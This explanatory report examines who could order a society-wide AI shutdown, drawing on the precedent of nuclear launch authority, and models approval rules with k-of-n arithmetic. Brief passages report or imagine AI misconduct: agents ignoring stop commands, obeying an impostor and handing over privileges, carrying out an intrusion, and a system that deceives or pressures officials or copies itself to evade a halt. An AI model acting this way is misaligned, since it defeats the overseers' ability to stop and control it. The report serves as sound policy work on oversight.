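# Who may order a society-wide AI shutdown, and how that authority is designed

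## What a society-wide AI shutdown order is, and who could give one

A society-wide AI shutdown would stop the AI systems of many developers or operators at once, across one or more countries. It would be triggered by a shutdown order, which is a binding instruction to stop running or training AI systems. Nobody has yet given an order on that scale. The nearest precedent is the US order that took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline in June 2026, which concerned a single company.

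Large AI models run in data centres, and the company that made a model often does not own the machines it runs on. The developer trains the model and controls its weights, the numbers that make it work. The operator runs the model or the data centre, and so has to carry out any shutdown order. The host state is the country where the data centre is located, which may not be the developer's home country.

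Most public discussion uses the term "kill switch". Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University, apply it to anything that lets an organisation quickly shut down a process it believes is contributing to ongoing harm. Refineries and chemical plants have kill switches as standard equipment. Interest in an AI version grew during 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) did things their makers had not intended. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cites a September poll in which half of American adults wanted a pause in AI development, and criticises lawmakers for leaving it unclear who would use a kill switch, on what, and when. China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents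 alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### Authority and capability

Authority is the recognised right to give a shutdown order, while capability is the practical means to stop a system. People can easily have one without the other.

In early 2026 Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, repeatedly told her own AI agent to stop deleting her emails. It kept deleting them until she did the digital equivalent of pulling the plug, Fortune (2026) reported. She had the right to stop it, since the agent and the inbox were hers, but her commands didn't work. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a long legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes the opposite case. A stranger with no authority over an agent changed his display name to match its owner's and told it to shut down. The agent obeyed, and it also deleted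 its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

Governments face the same split. In South Korea, the head of any central agency may require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. But the agencies cannot shut systems down themselves, and Perez doubts that a power spread across so many of them could work in a real emergency. In the United States, a utility can physically disconnect a data centre, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could make that happen both quickly and lawfully.

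Perez tried to count whether legal or institutional authority or technology is more often missing when an AI system is not stopped. He had two language models classify 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, settled their disagreements by rules fixed beforehand, and kept the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central. In 972 of them, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, a private firm withdrew it in 76 cases, an agency ordered the halt in 58, a court ordered it in 41, a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34, and a built-in technical cutoff worked in 32. He then looked at 632 incidents in which a stop was conceivable but did not exist. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in 126.

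That figure supports the view that law is the bottleneck largely because Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. For agents, technology was missing more often than authority (30 cases to 5). Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about a frontier model in a data centre. Still, a law that granted authority without improving technical capability would probably change little in the agent cases.

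### From noticing to restarting

A shutdown has six steps and can stall at any of them. Someone notices the danger, someone decides to act, someone authenticates and sends the order, operators carry it out, someone checks that the systems have stopped, and someone permits a restart.

The job of noticing a problem falls first to the developer or the business using the model, and either may miss it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported on a trial of Anthropic's monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Half were never caught in the ten runs, and only eight were caught every time. A victim may notice before the developer or business does. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days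 later. Until then, Hugging Face could not have told a government whose system to stop.

A shutdown decision can stall even when the evidence is good. Hall notes in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that people would have to decide before they had all the information. Michael Vermeer, a RAND Corporation scientist whom Hall interviewed, thinks companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because stopping loses them money and lets competitors get ahead. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system might itself cause the delay by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise act. Human reluctance alone may also be enough to delay the decision. Aviation rules require pilots to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but according to Perez, they do so about 3% of the time.

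Then the order has to reach the right people, and they have to believe it is valid. The impostor who shut down someone else's agent shows why a recipient should check both who is asking and whether that person may order this particular action. Checking takes time, and so does finding the recipient. Feldgoise and colleagues list "who owns the mechanism, and how does one contact them?" among the questions that anyone issuing an order must be able to answer. Perez would keep the AI system out of this step, so that it neither judges whether a command is valid nor controls the means of enforcing it.

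Operators can delay the next step by refusing, by being out of reach, or because an intruder has compromised their systems. Colgan and colleagues observe that a court order could deal with a refusal, but not quickly. Sometimes an operator has good reason to be slow. If a chemical plant is shut down abruptly, the heat and pressure inside may cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained staff shut it down in a set sequence. An AI system halfway through moving money or scheduling surgery may need similar care.

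There is little law on checking that AI systems have stopped, and even less on restarting them. Perez finds that none of the duties to stop a system in the EU's AI Act requires anyone to confirm that it is no longer running. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete its face-recognition models in 2021, it relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Perez also reviewed forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found none that specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence. If nobody has named that person in advance, a halt could drag on because no official wants to approve the restart, or end too early because of pressure from customers.

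### What an order can target

A shutdown order has to specify what must stop. Halting training prevents new models from being created but leaves those already in use running. Halting inference, the running of a model, cuts off its answers to everyone. Even then, Perez points out, the program that was calling the model may carry on with instructions it has already received, and halting inference does not recall messages the program has sent or reverse payments it has made.

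A narrower order would block some users' access, such as one account or one pattern of use. Axios reported that Salesforce sells a tool that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. The least selective target is an entire data centre. Shutting one down also stops whatever else it hosts, and backup power may keep the machines running after the grid connection is cut.

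Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, but accept that an agent running loose without its operator's knowledge may call for several broad measures at once. The choice of measure also determines how many people must receive the order. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues note, the sites that could run a dangerous system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. An order against training might go to a handful of companies, while an order against running a model could need to reach a very large number of recipients, including some the issuer doesn't know about.

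Withdrawing one model is a fairly ordinary event. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist output. The developer knows exactly what it is withdrawing, and its customers can go to a competitor. In a society-wide shutdown, someone must first define which systems the order covers, such as every model above some size or the products built on them. They must then find the operators and reach them all at roughly the same time, and customers would have no competitor to go to. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments rehearse by shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, which would also require a list of the services covered.

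### Who might hold the power

There are eight plausible holders.

- A head of government could decide quickly and speak for the whole state, but would depend on others for the facts.
- A minister or regulator could act under a statute, as agencies in South Korea and Vietnam already may, and as the US Secretary of Homeland Security could under the AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress.
- A legislature could vote for a halt, though it is better placed to settle beforehand who may order one.
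- A court could order a halt when someone brings a case, as a Brazilian court did in 2022 with face recognition in the São Paulo metro.
- A developer could stop its own models without asking anyone, and has no power over a rival's.
- An infrastructure company, such as a cloud provider, chipmaker or electricity supplier, could withhold what the model runs on, often with little idea of what the model is doing.
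- An international body could in principle act across borders, but none of the international agreements that Perez examined contains a binding power to halt anything.
- A group could act jointly, as antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers did against the Conficker computer worm from 2008, in a coalition that by one participant's account could not force its members to do anything because they would have quit.

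Responsibility for a shutdown is often shared. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act divides it among the person overseeing the system, the business using it, the provider and a public regulator. The Act requires these systems to have a stop button but doesn't give the regulator the power to press it.

### Missed emergencies and false halts

Whoever holds the power can fail to order a needed shutdown in time (a missed emergency) or order one that isn't needed (a false halt).

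Perez finds both in a simple stopping device, the red button on an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened round his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the button. He died ten days later. But a needless emergency stop can also injure riders, and Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

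Any design for stopping AI involves the same trade-off between missing real emergencies and acting on false alarms, because the evidence for the two overlaps. Lowering the standard of proof means the decision-maker will catch more real emergencies but also act on more software faults that only look like them, and raising it reduces both. Requiring more people to agree usually works like a higher standard, and letting more people act alone works like a lower one. Better monitoring can ease the trade-off by making real emergencies easier to tell from false alarms, which reduces both kinds of error. Having an order lapse after a few hours also helps because it limits the harm from a false halt, though it doesn't make false halts less frequent.

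How readily to order a shutdown depends on how much harm comes from failing to halt a system and how much from halting one needlessly, and there is more evidence on the first. Of the 972 incidents in which nothing stopped the system, Perez judged that in 340 someone had a stop available and did not use it. There is no matching count of needless halts, because the database records harms from AI, not harms from switching it off. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns businesses that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world. This is plausible, but nobody has a measured figure to compare with the 340.

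### One model in three countries

Suppose a US company has trained a model and runs it on rented servers in the United States, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Hospitals in all three countries use the model to sort urgent referrals, and banks use it to screen payments. Late one evening, the company's staff see signs that the model is acting against instructions. It is starting jobs that nobody asked for, and its logs do not match the traffic leaving the servers. This could be a logging fault or the start of something much worse, and the staff do not expect to know which before morning.

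The company is the developer, the firms that own the servers are operators, and the three countries are host states. Switching off this one model would be a withdrawal, though it would involve many of the difficulties of a society-wide shutdown. It would become a society-wide shutdown if the staff found copies on machines the company does not rent, or if rival developers began reporting the same signs.

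The staff who noticed must persuade a chief executive who stands to lose the hospitals' business. She can probably stop the model from answering requests, but she does not know what the hospitals will do without it at two in the morning. The US government can give the company orders, but the other servers are abroad. British ministers may have no procedure ready, because their government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US*). The Emirati authorities might want to see the evidence first, which is a set of logs that the company no longer trusts.

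## Who may order a nuclear launch

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president need not consult anyone first, and no adviser, general or court can veto the order. This arrangement is called sole authority. It is a well-documented example of a government deciding in advance who may give a drastic order at any hour and on uncertain evidence, though rules for starting an attack may be poorly suited to stopping AI.

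The president's power to order a nuclear launch rests more on policy and custom than on any detailed statute. *All the King's Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists study (Knight-Boyle, 2025), traces it to August 1945. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the order to bomb Hiroshima, and President Truman had little to do with it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later called Truman's role "one of noninterference". The day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall replied that it was not to be used on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. The National Security Council put the rule in writing in 1948. By then Truman was also refusing to give the military custody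 of the bombs, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

So sole authority began as a way to prevent nuclear use. As the Soviet threat grew, officials came to defend it mainly as a way to launch quickly.

Truman and his successors would not share the decision with allies either. Under a 1943 agreement, Britain and the United States each needed the other's consent to use atomic weapons against anyone else. That agreement lapsed in 1946, and afterwards Britain could get only a right to be consulted, without a veto. A 1958 agreement made even consultation depend on the "circumstances at the time", and NATO guidelines of 1962 promised it "if time permits".

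### From warning to launch

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who once worked at the National Security Council, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. Planners built the system for the first kind, which begins with a warning of incoming missiles. The times below come from Knight-Boyle, except for the missile's flight time, which comes from Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, a Council on Foreign Relations explainer.

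| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of missile engines | Almost at once |
| Assessment | Warning crews judge how likely a real attack is | Within minutes of the enemy launch |
| Conference call | Duty officers bring in senior officials and the president | Possibly minutes after the enemy launch |
| Radar check | Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight | About 10 minutes after the enemy launch |
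| Decision | The president chooses a strike or decides to wait | Less than 10 minutes available |
| Order | The Pentagon's command centre sends a coded message to the crews | About 1 minute |
| Launch from silos | Crews check the message and turn their keys | As little as 2 minutes after receiving it |
| Launch from submarines | Crews check the message and prepare the missiles | About 15 minutes after receiving it |
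| Impact | Missiles from Russia reach the United States | About 30 minutes after the enemy launch |

The call would normally include the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. In a sudden, massive attack, the duty officer would probably add the president immediately, and some advisers might be out of reach. The president can ignore the advice of those who join.

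A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase called the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strikes. Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense to use in a hurry, and a later aide compared the simplified version to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also ask for a strike that is not in the book, but in a crisis the planners would have time to prepare only a small one.

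The president gives the order by reading out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves only that the caller is the president. The command centre then sends the crews a message containing the separate codes that unlock the weapons, and the crews check the message's authentication codes against a sealed card from a safe. Nobody can recall the missiles once they have left. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen, and wondered how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

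If the president contacts the military first, the order follows the same route but without the deadline. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking his own staff why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He said the officer who receives such a call should reply that the military needs more information, which is not a refusal.

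### What locks and second keys prevent

Under the two-person rule, nobody may launch a nuclear weapon alone. The two officers in a missile crew must turn their keys at the same time, and a submarine launch reportedly takes four people. Permissive action links, coded locks that the United States began fitting in the 1960s, keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Before then, anyone with physical possession of a bomb could set it off. The Pentagon did not finish installing a comparable control for submarine missiles until 1997.

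These measures guard against a rogue officer, a thief or an accident. They don't restrain the president, because the unlocking codes go out with the president's order. The second officer is there to check the first, and neither reviews the president's decision.

Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) gave the underlying design problem its usual name, "always/never". Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. These requirements conflict because a lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who never receives the unlock code.

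Missile silos partly avoid this problem. Five crews control each squadron of fifty missiles, and votes from any two crews will launch them. This is a k-of-n rule, in which any k of n named parties can authorize an action. One rogue crew can't launch the missiles alone, but two crews can still launch them if the other three, with six of the ten officers, are lost or refuse.

Presidents have shifted between the two demands. In the 1950s communications were poor, so Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if a major attack came and they could not reach him in time. In 1961 John F. Kennedy's security adviser warned him that a subordinate could therefore start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Until 1968 standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during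 an attack. Lyndon Johnson cut these permissions back, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992, changes that better communications made possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space now support the president's authority.

In Feaver's formula, "never" means never without a proper order. A disastrous order from the president satisfies both halves.

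### Refusal, and the improvised checks of 1974 and 2021

The remaining check is the duty of military officers to refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the president's military advisers must transmit and carry out an order to use nuclear weapons, and may not block it merely because they think it unwise. Few people can judge whether such an order is legal. Launch crews in underground bunkers do not know why an order was given and are trained to presume it is lawful. In practice, the judgement falls to the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command.

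Nobody knows what would happen after a refusal. When Kehler was asked about this at a Senate hearing, he answered, "Well, I don't know." *President and Bomb*, a 2018 essay by the Columbia University professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, recounts the exchange and concludes that a determined president could override the process.

Senior officials have twice tried to add a check of their own. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour, reportedly told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before acting on a nuclear order. No written instruction has surfaced, and accounts differ on whether he meant only nuclear orders or any unusual order from the White House.

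The second attempt came in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came from President Trump. Critics accused Milley of inserting himself into a chain of command he wasn't part of. That September, he told Congress that he had only reminded the officers of a procedure that already included him as an adviser, and that the president had the authority to launch.

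Either way, these were weak safeguards. As Knight-Boyle points out, the officers had no obligation to follow Schlesinger's or Milley's instructions over the president's, and a phone call to Milley might not have stopped anything. Schlesinger and Milley were also asking officers to put personal loyalty or private judgement ahead of the formal rules, which is a dangerous habit for an army to form even when the official means well.

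### The arguments for one decision-maker and for several

The usual defence of sole authority starts with speed, which matters for retaliation but not for a first strike, where the president is not racing incoming missiles. Silo missiles sit in known places, an attacker could destroy them within half an hour, and searching for a second official could use up the time left to decide. But Dumbacher notes that US forces can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack, before the enemy's missiles land. There is still a reason to keep retaliation fast. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that on an ordinary day, with only some submarines at sea and no bombers on alert, losing the silo missiles would greatly reduce the president's later options.

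Requiring a second official's consent might also weaken deterrence. An enemy might be more willing to attack if it thought that American officials would argue over the response, or that killing one of them would block it. Here too, a rule confined to first strikes would leave the threat of retaliation intact. But allies without nuclear weapons rely on the American promise to defend them, which has always included the option of using nuclear weapons first, and that promise would be less certain if a second official could refuse.

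The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* credits the present procedure with supporting civilian control by placing the power to launch with the presidency rather than the military. Knight-Boyle objects that requiring a second signature would give an unelected official a veto over an elected president, and that a defence secretary whom the president appointed would be a poor check. These two objections are in tension, since an appointee who never refuses is hardly a threat to democracy. The present system also already relies on unelected generals to refuse an illegal order, so giving that job to a civilian would arguably strengthen civilian control.

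People who want the president to share the launch decision worry that a president may be unstable, drunk or simply wrong. Nixon drank heavily towards the end of his presidency, and doctors diagnosed Reagan with Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 20* argues that elections, impeachment and removal by the cabinet are far too slow to stop a launch. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, made this worry more pressing. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argues that Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to unwise nuclear use.

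Kehler calls a president starting a nuclear war out of the blue "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". Weaver agrees, but concedes that little protects against a president who behaves erratically during a war. The law is also more permissive during a war. In Weaver's example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it demonstrably saved 170 million Americans. Weaver's concession seems to matter more than the reassurance, because a president is most likely to consider nuclear weapons during a war.

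False warnings are another reason for caution, but a weaker argument for requiring a second decision-maker. In 2018 a state employee in Hawaii pushed the wrong button and sent residents an alert about an incoming missile. The employee's agency took 38 minutes to text a correction, longer than a missile from Russia takes to arrive. The military had detected nothing, so the president was never close to acting on the alert. But if the military's own sensors are wrong, a second official looking at the same data may well make the same mistake, so more time to decide would probably help more than requiring a second person's approval.

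### Proposals for reform

The best-known bill is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who has since proposed an AI shutdown law. LegiList (2025), a site that summarises bills, describes it as a ban on spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A US strike counts as first use if nobody has confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. The ban could therefore apply while enemy missiles are still in flight, if those missiles don't yet count as a strike.

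Critics say that the bill would restrict the president too much in a war already under way, when the constitution gives the commander-in-chief the most freedom. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who supported the bill as a good step, worried that it might restrict the president too little. In a *Q&A* with Princeton Alumni Weekly, he imagined a president deciding on an ill-conceived nuclear strike during a war that Congress had authorised years earlier. According to LegiList's summary of the current text, an old declaration of war would not be enough without express approval for a nuclear strike, which answers at least part of his concern.

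*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes that, before a first strike, the defence secretary certify that the order came from the president and the attorney general certify that it was lawful. Either could name a deputy to do this. Congress would have no part in the individual decision. Certification would not be required if the country were under enemy attack, so it would not slow retaliation.

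They present this as protection for presidents as well as against them. Officers might all comply with a strike that a president ordered without enough thought, or they might refuse a justified order because they doubt that it is genuine or object to it morally. Requiring two certifications would give them a legal reason to resist the rash order and obey the justified one. The requirement would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to inject a false order.

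The exemption is the weak point because somebody would have to decide whether the country was under attack, possibly while the president insisted that it was. Knight-Boyle thinks that arguing over this could delay an order or confuse the chain of command. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply published by Duke University, defends the existing system on the grounds that it has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record is real, but it includes no case in which a president ordered a first strike and officials had to decide what to do. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal, an approach similar to Betts and Waxman's.

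William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina want to give the president more time. In *The Button* (2020) and in testimony to the Senate, they proposed taking silo missiles off high alert and ending the option to launch on warning. The president could then no longer launch them within minutes because of a false alarm. Weaver has two objections. The guidance systems of the current Minuteman missiles were designed to run all the time and often fail to restart after maintenance, so nobody knows how many missiles could return to alert. And if both Russia and the United States took missiles off alert, a crisis could set off a race to put them back on, and the winner would have an incentive to strike first. A replacement for the ageing Minuteman could be designed to avoid the first problem, but the second would apply to any missile.

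Dumbacher describes a compromise in which the president decides during an attack but orders the military not to carry out the decision until a set hour. She expects the military to reject it because of its effect on deterrence and allies' confidence.

### Where the bills stand

None of the proposals has become law. After the 2017 hearing, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Bob Corker, saw no legislative solution, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Just Security's *2022 Update* (2022) criticised Congress for not acting after January 2021 either. Markey introduced the current *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* in January 2025 with six co-sponsors, and it went to committee. Lieu's House version went to two committees, and the bill tracker WTFVote (2025) lists no later action. Markey also drafted an amendment to put the same limit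 into the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). Dumbacher thinks the legislation is unlikely to advance, although 61% of Americans in a 2023 poll were uncomfortable with sole authority. The bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

The Iran war has tested how much Congress can do by other means. In June 2026 both chambers voted to direct the president to withdraw US forces, the first time they had done so since the War Powers Act of 1973 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The war went on. The resolution did not have the force of law, as The Steady State and Curlee (2026) explain in *Hold Fast*. A funding ban like Markey and Lieu's would have that force, but Congress would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The June votes, 215 to 208 in the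 House and 50 to 48 in the Senate, fell well short of two-thirds.

By autumn, campaigners were again asking Congress to step in. In late October, Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026) sought signatures for a statement about what it described as multiple threats. More than 200 groups had joined by the end of the month, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). Meanwhile, Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026), quoting the senior official Elbridge Colby, reported that the Pentagon was giving the president more nuclear options.

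Knight-Boyle reluctantly comes close to the position of those who defend sole authority. She finds the drawbacks of each alternative unacceptable and concludes that only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove the risk. Her argument is convincing against a general two-person rule, which could leave the country unable to respond if one of the two were dead. It is less convincing against Betts and Waxman's proposal, whose exemption avoids that problem but creates an argument over when it applies.

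### Other countries, and the submarine B-59

Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each reportedly have a briefcase connected to the nuclear command network. Published accounts differ on whether the president can order a launch alone or needs one of the other two to confirm the order.

In Britain the prime minister decides whether to launch. Each new prime minister also writes a letter of last resort to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, who would open it only if an attack had destroyed the government. In it, the prime minister reportedly tells them either to retaliate, to hold fire, to use their own judgement or to place themselves under an ally's command. Like Eisenhower's advance permissions, the letter is meant for a situation in which the leader can no longer give orders, but it can also instruct commanders not to fire.

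India and Pakistan have formal committees for authorising nuclear use. In India, a political council chaired by the prime minister authorises use, with advice from a second council chaired by the national security adviser. Pakistan's National Command Authority, also chaired by the prime minister, includes ministers and military chiefs. Officials describe its decisions as collective, but many outside analysts doubt that the civilians could overrule the army.

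The most famous case of shared authority working comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the heat was extreme, and the boat carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. In the popular version, Savitsky could fire it only if both the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, agreed, and Arkhipov refused.

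Much of this is uncertain. The main account of the order to ready the torpedo comes from Orlov, and other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing. Some said that the crews needed permission from Moscow in any case. Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment later, after the boat had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and gunfire and Savitsky took it for an attack. There is also no good evidence of a formal vote. Arkhipov may simply have calmed the captain down, which a trusted colleague could have done without any right of veto. He was also on board only because he happened to be assigned to that submarine. According to the same accounts, the captain and the political officer on the other submarines sent to Cuba could have made the decision by themselves.

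## How many people should have to agree to stop AI

Requiring a second person's consent can prevent a nuclear launch, as it may have done when Vasily Arkhipov reportedly withheld his consent aboard the submarine B-59. For an AI shutdown, the same requirement would let one official keep a possibly dangerous system running. Whether a second decision-maker makes people safer therefore depends on what the order does, so anyone designing a shutdown process should check each premise of the nuclear comparison before copying nuclear launch rules.

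### Which parts of the nuclear analogy hold

Nobody can recall a missile in flight, but operators can usually switch an AI system back on, so a mistaken halt is a smaller error than a mistaken launch. It can still do serious harm. A patient may die while a hospital manages without its model, and a month-long halt could bankrupt firms that depended on the model. With nuclear weapons, the error that nobody can undo is mostly giving an order that should not have been given, whereas with AI it may be failing to order a halt, if the system uses the time to copy itself onto machines that nobody can trace. In Feaver's terms, the designer of a shutdown rule therefore has less reason to put "never" ahead of "always".

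The US government owns its nuclear warheads and employs the officers who guard them, but companies own most large AI models. A president who ordered an AI shutdown would be instructing engineers outside the military chain of command, and would need a statute or an emergency power to compel them. Requiring several signatures on government shutdown orders also would not stop a developer from withdrawing its own model.

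Requiring many people to act makes a rogue missile launch difficult, because the missile stays in its silo if enough of them refuse. It also makes a complete AI halt difficult, since the system is already running and an operator who refuses leaves it on. If an order goes to twenty operators who are each 95% likely to comply promptly, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all twenty comply is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The coded locks on warheads don't transfer easily to AI either, because a warhead does nothing until someone unlocks it, whereas an AI system in service is already operating.

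Two of the arguments for letting one person order a missile launch depend on having an enemy. The deterrence argument doesn't apply to an AI shutdown, because threatening to switch off one's own computers would deter nobody. The speed argument still applies, but less precisely. Planners know a missile's flight time to within a few minutes, but nobody knows whether a government would have minutes or weeks between noticing a dangerous AI system and losing the chance to stop it.

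The procedural lessons therefore apply to an AI shutdown. Approvers must be reachable at any hour, recipients must be able to tell a genuine order from a forgery, and people who look at the same faulty sensor will tend to make the same mistake. The strong presumption against acting and the chain of command do not apply, and none of these lessons settles how many people should have to agree.

### The arithmetic of a k-of-n rule

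Suppose a shutdown order needs approval from any k of n officials, just as a missile launch needs votes from any two of five crews. Each official approves with probability h in a real emergency and f in a false alarm. If they judge independently, the chance of an order is

P = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where p is h in a real emergency and f in a false alarm. C(n, j) is the number of ways of picking j people out of n, so each term gives the chance that exactly j officials approve. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, use the same formula for organisations that choose investment projects. Turning down a good project corresponds to a missed emergency, and accepting a bad one corresponds to a false halt.

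If two of three officials must approve, and each has h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the chance of an order in a real emergency is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896. The values of h and f are invented, because nobody has measured how well officials judge such alarms.

| Rule | Chance of an order in a real emergency | Chance of an order in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Any 1 of 3 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
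| Any 2 of 3 | 0.896 | 0.028 |
| All 3 of 3 | 0.512 | 0.001 |

In this example, a government that requires two of three officials to agree misses about half as many emergencies as one that relies on a single official, and it orders fewer than a third as many false halts. Sharing authority therefore need not make a government more reluctant to act. Requiring unanimity does make it more reluctant, and it then misses nearly half of all real emergencies.

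The best choice among the three shared rules depends on how often alarms are real and how much harm each error does. Assume, for example, that 5% of alarms are real and that a missed emergency does R times as much harm as a false halt. Requiring one approval instead of two raises the chance of a shutdown order by 0.096 in a real emergency and by 0.243 in a false alarm. This reduces expected harm if 0.05 × 0.096 × R is greater than 0.95 × 0.243, so R must exceed about 48. Requiring all three approvals is better than requiring two only if R is below about 1.3. Between those values, requiring two of three is best.

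The figure of 48 also means that if all three officials look at the alarm and exactly one approves a halt, the odds are about 48 to 1 that the alarm is false. If exactly two approve, the odds are only 1.3 to 1 that it is false, and if all three do, it is real about 96% of the time. Under a rule that lets one official order a halt, about 48 of every 49 halts that the other two oppose would therefore be responses to false alarms. That rule could still be sensible if missing a real emergency were bad enough.

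These cut-offs depend heavily on the share of alarms that are real. If half were real, a single approval would be best once R passed 2.5. If only one in a hundred were real, R would have to pass about 250, and unanimity would be best for R up to about 7. Someone who wants any regulator to be able to halt AI and someone who wants the whole cabinet to agree may disagree only about how many alarms are real, or about how a few hours without AI compares with the disaster that the halt might prevent. An R above 48 is easy to believe for a two-hour pause of one model, but harder to believe for an indefinite halt to every large model in a country, unless the feared disaster is enormous.

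Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the best k rises as bad projects become more common or more costly. It also rises as the committee grows, but by less than the number of new members. When members are equally prone to both kinds of error, k should rise by about one for every two people added. In the shutdown example, requiring three of five officials to agree would produce a halt in 94% of real emergencies and 0.9% of false alarms, better on both counts than two of three. Sah and Stiglitz also point out that if evaluation cost nothing, a large enough committee could make almost no errors.

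They also ask whether members would vote on their own evidence or try to offset each other's mistakes. If each member is more likely than not to approve a good project, and likewise to reject a bad one, voting with that evidence is better than voting against it, whatever the others do. The proof doesn't cover a member who ignores the evidence and always votes no. An official might plausibly do this if they expect blame for a false halt and hope someone else will prevent the disaster.

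### When the approvers hear one briefing

The formula's least realistic assumption is that officials judge independently. Officials woken at night will probably all hear the same briefing, from one team relying on one company's logs.

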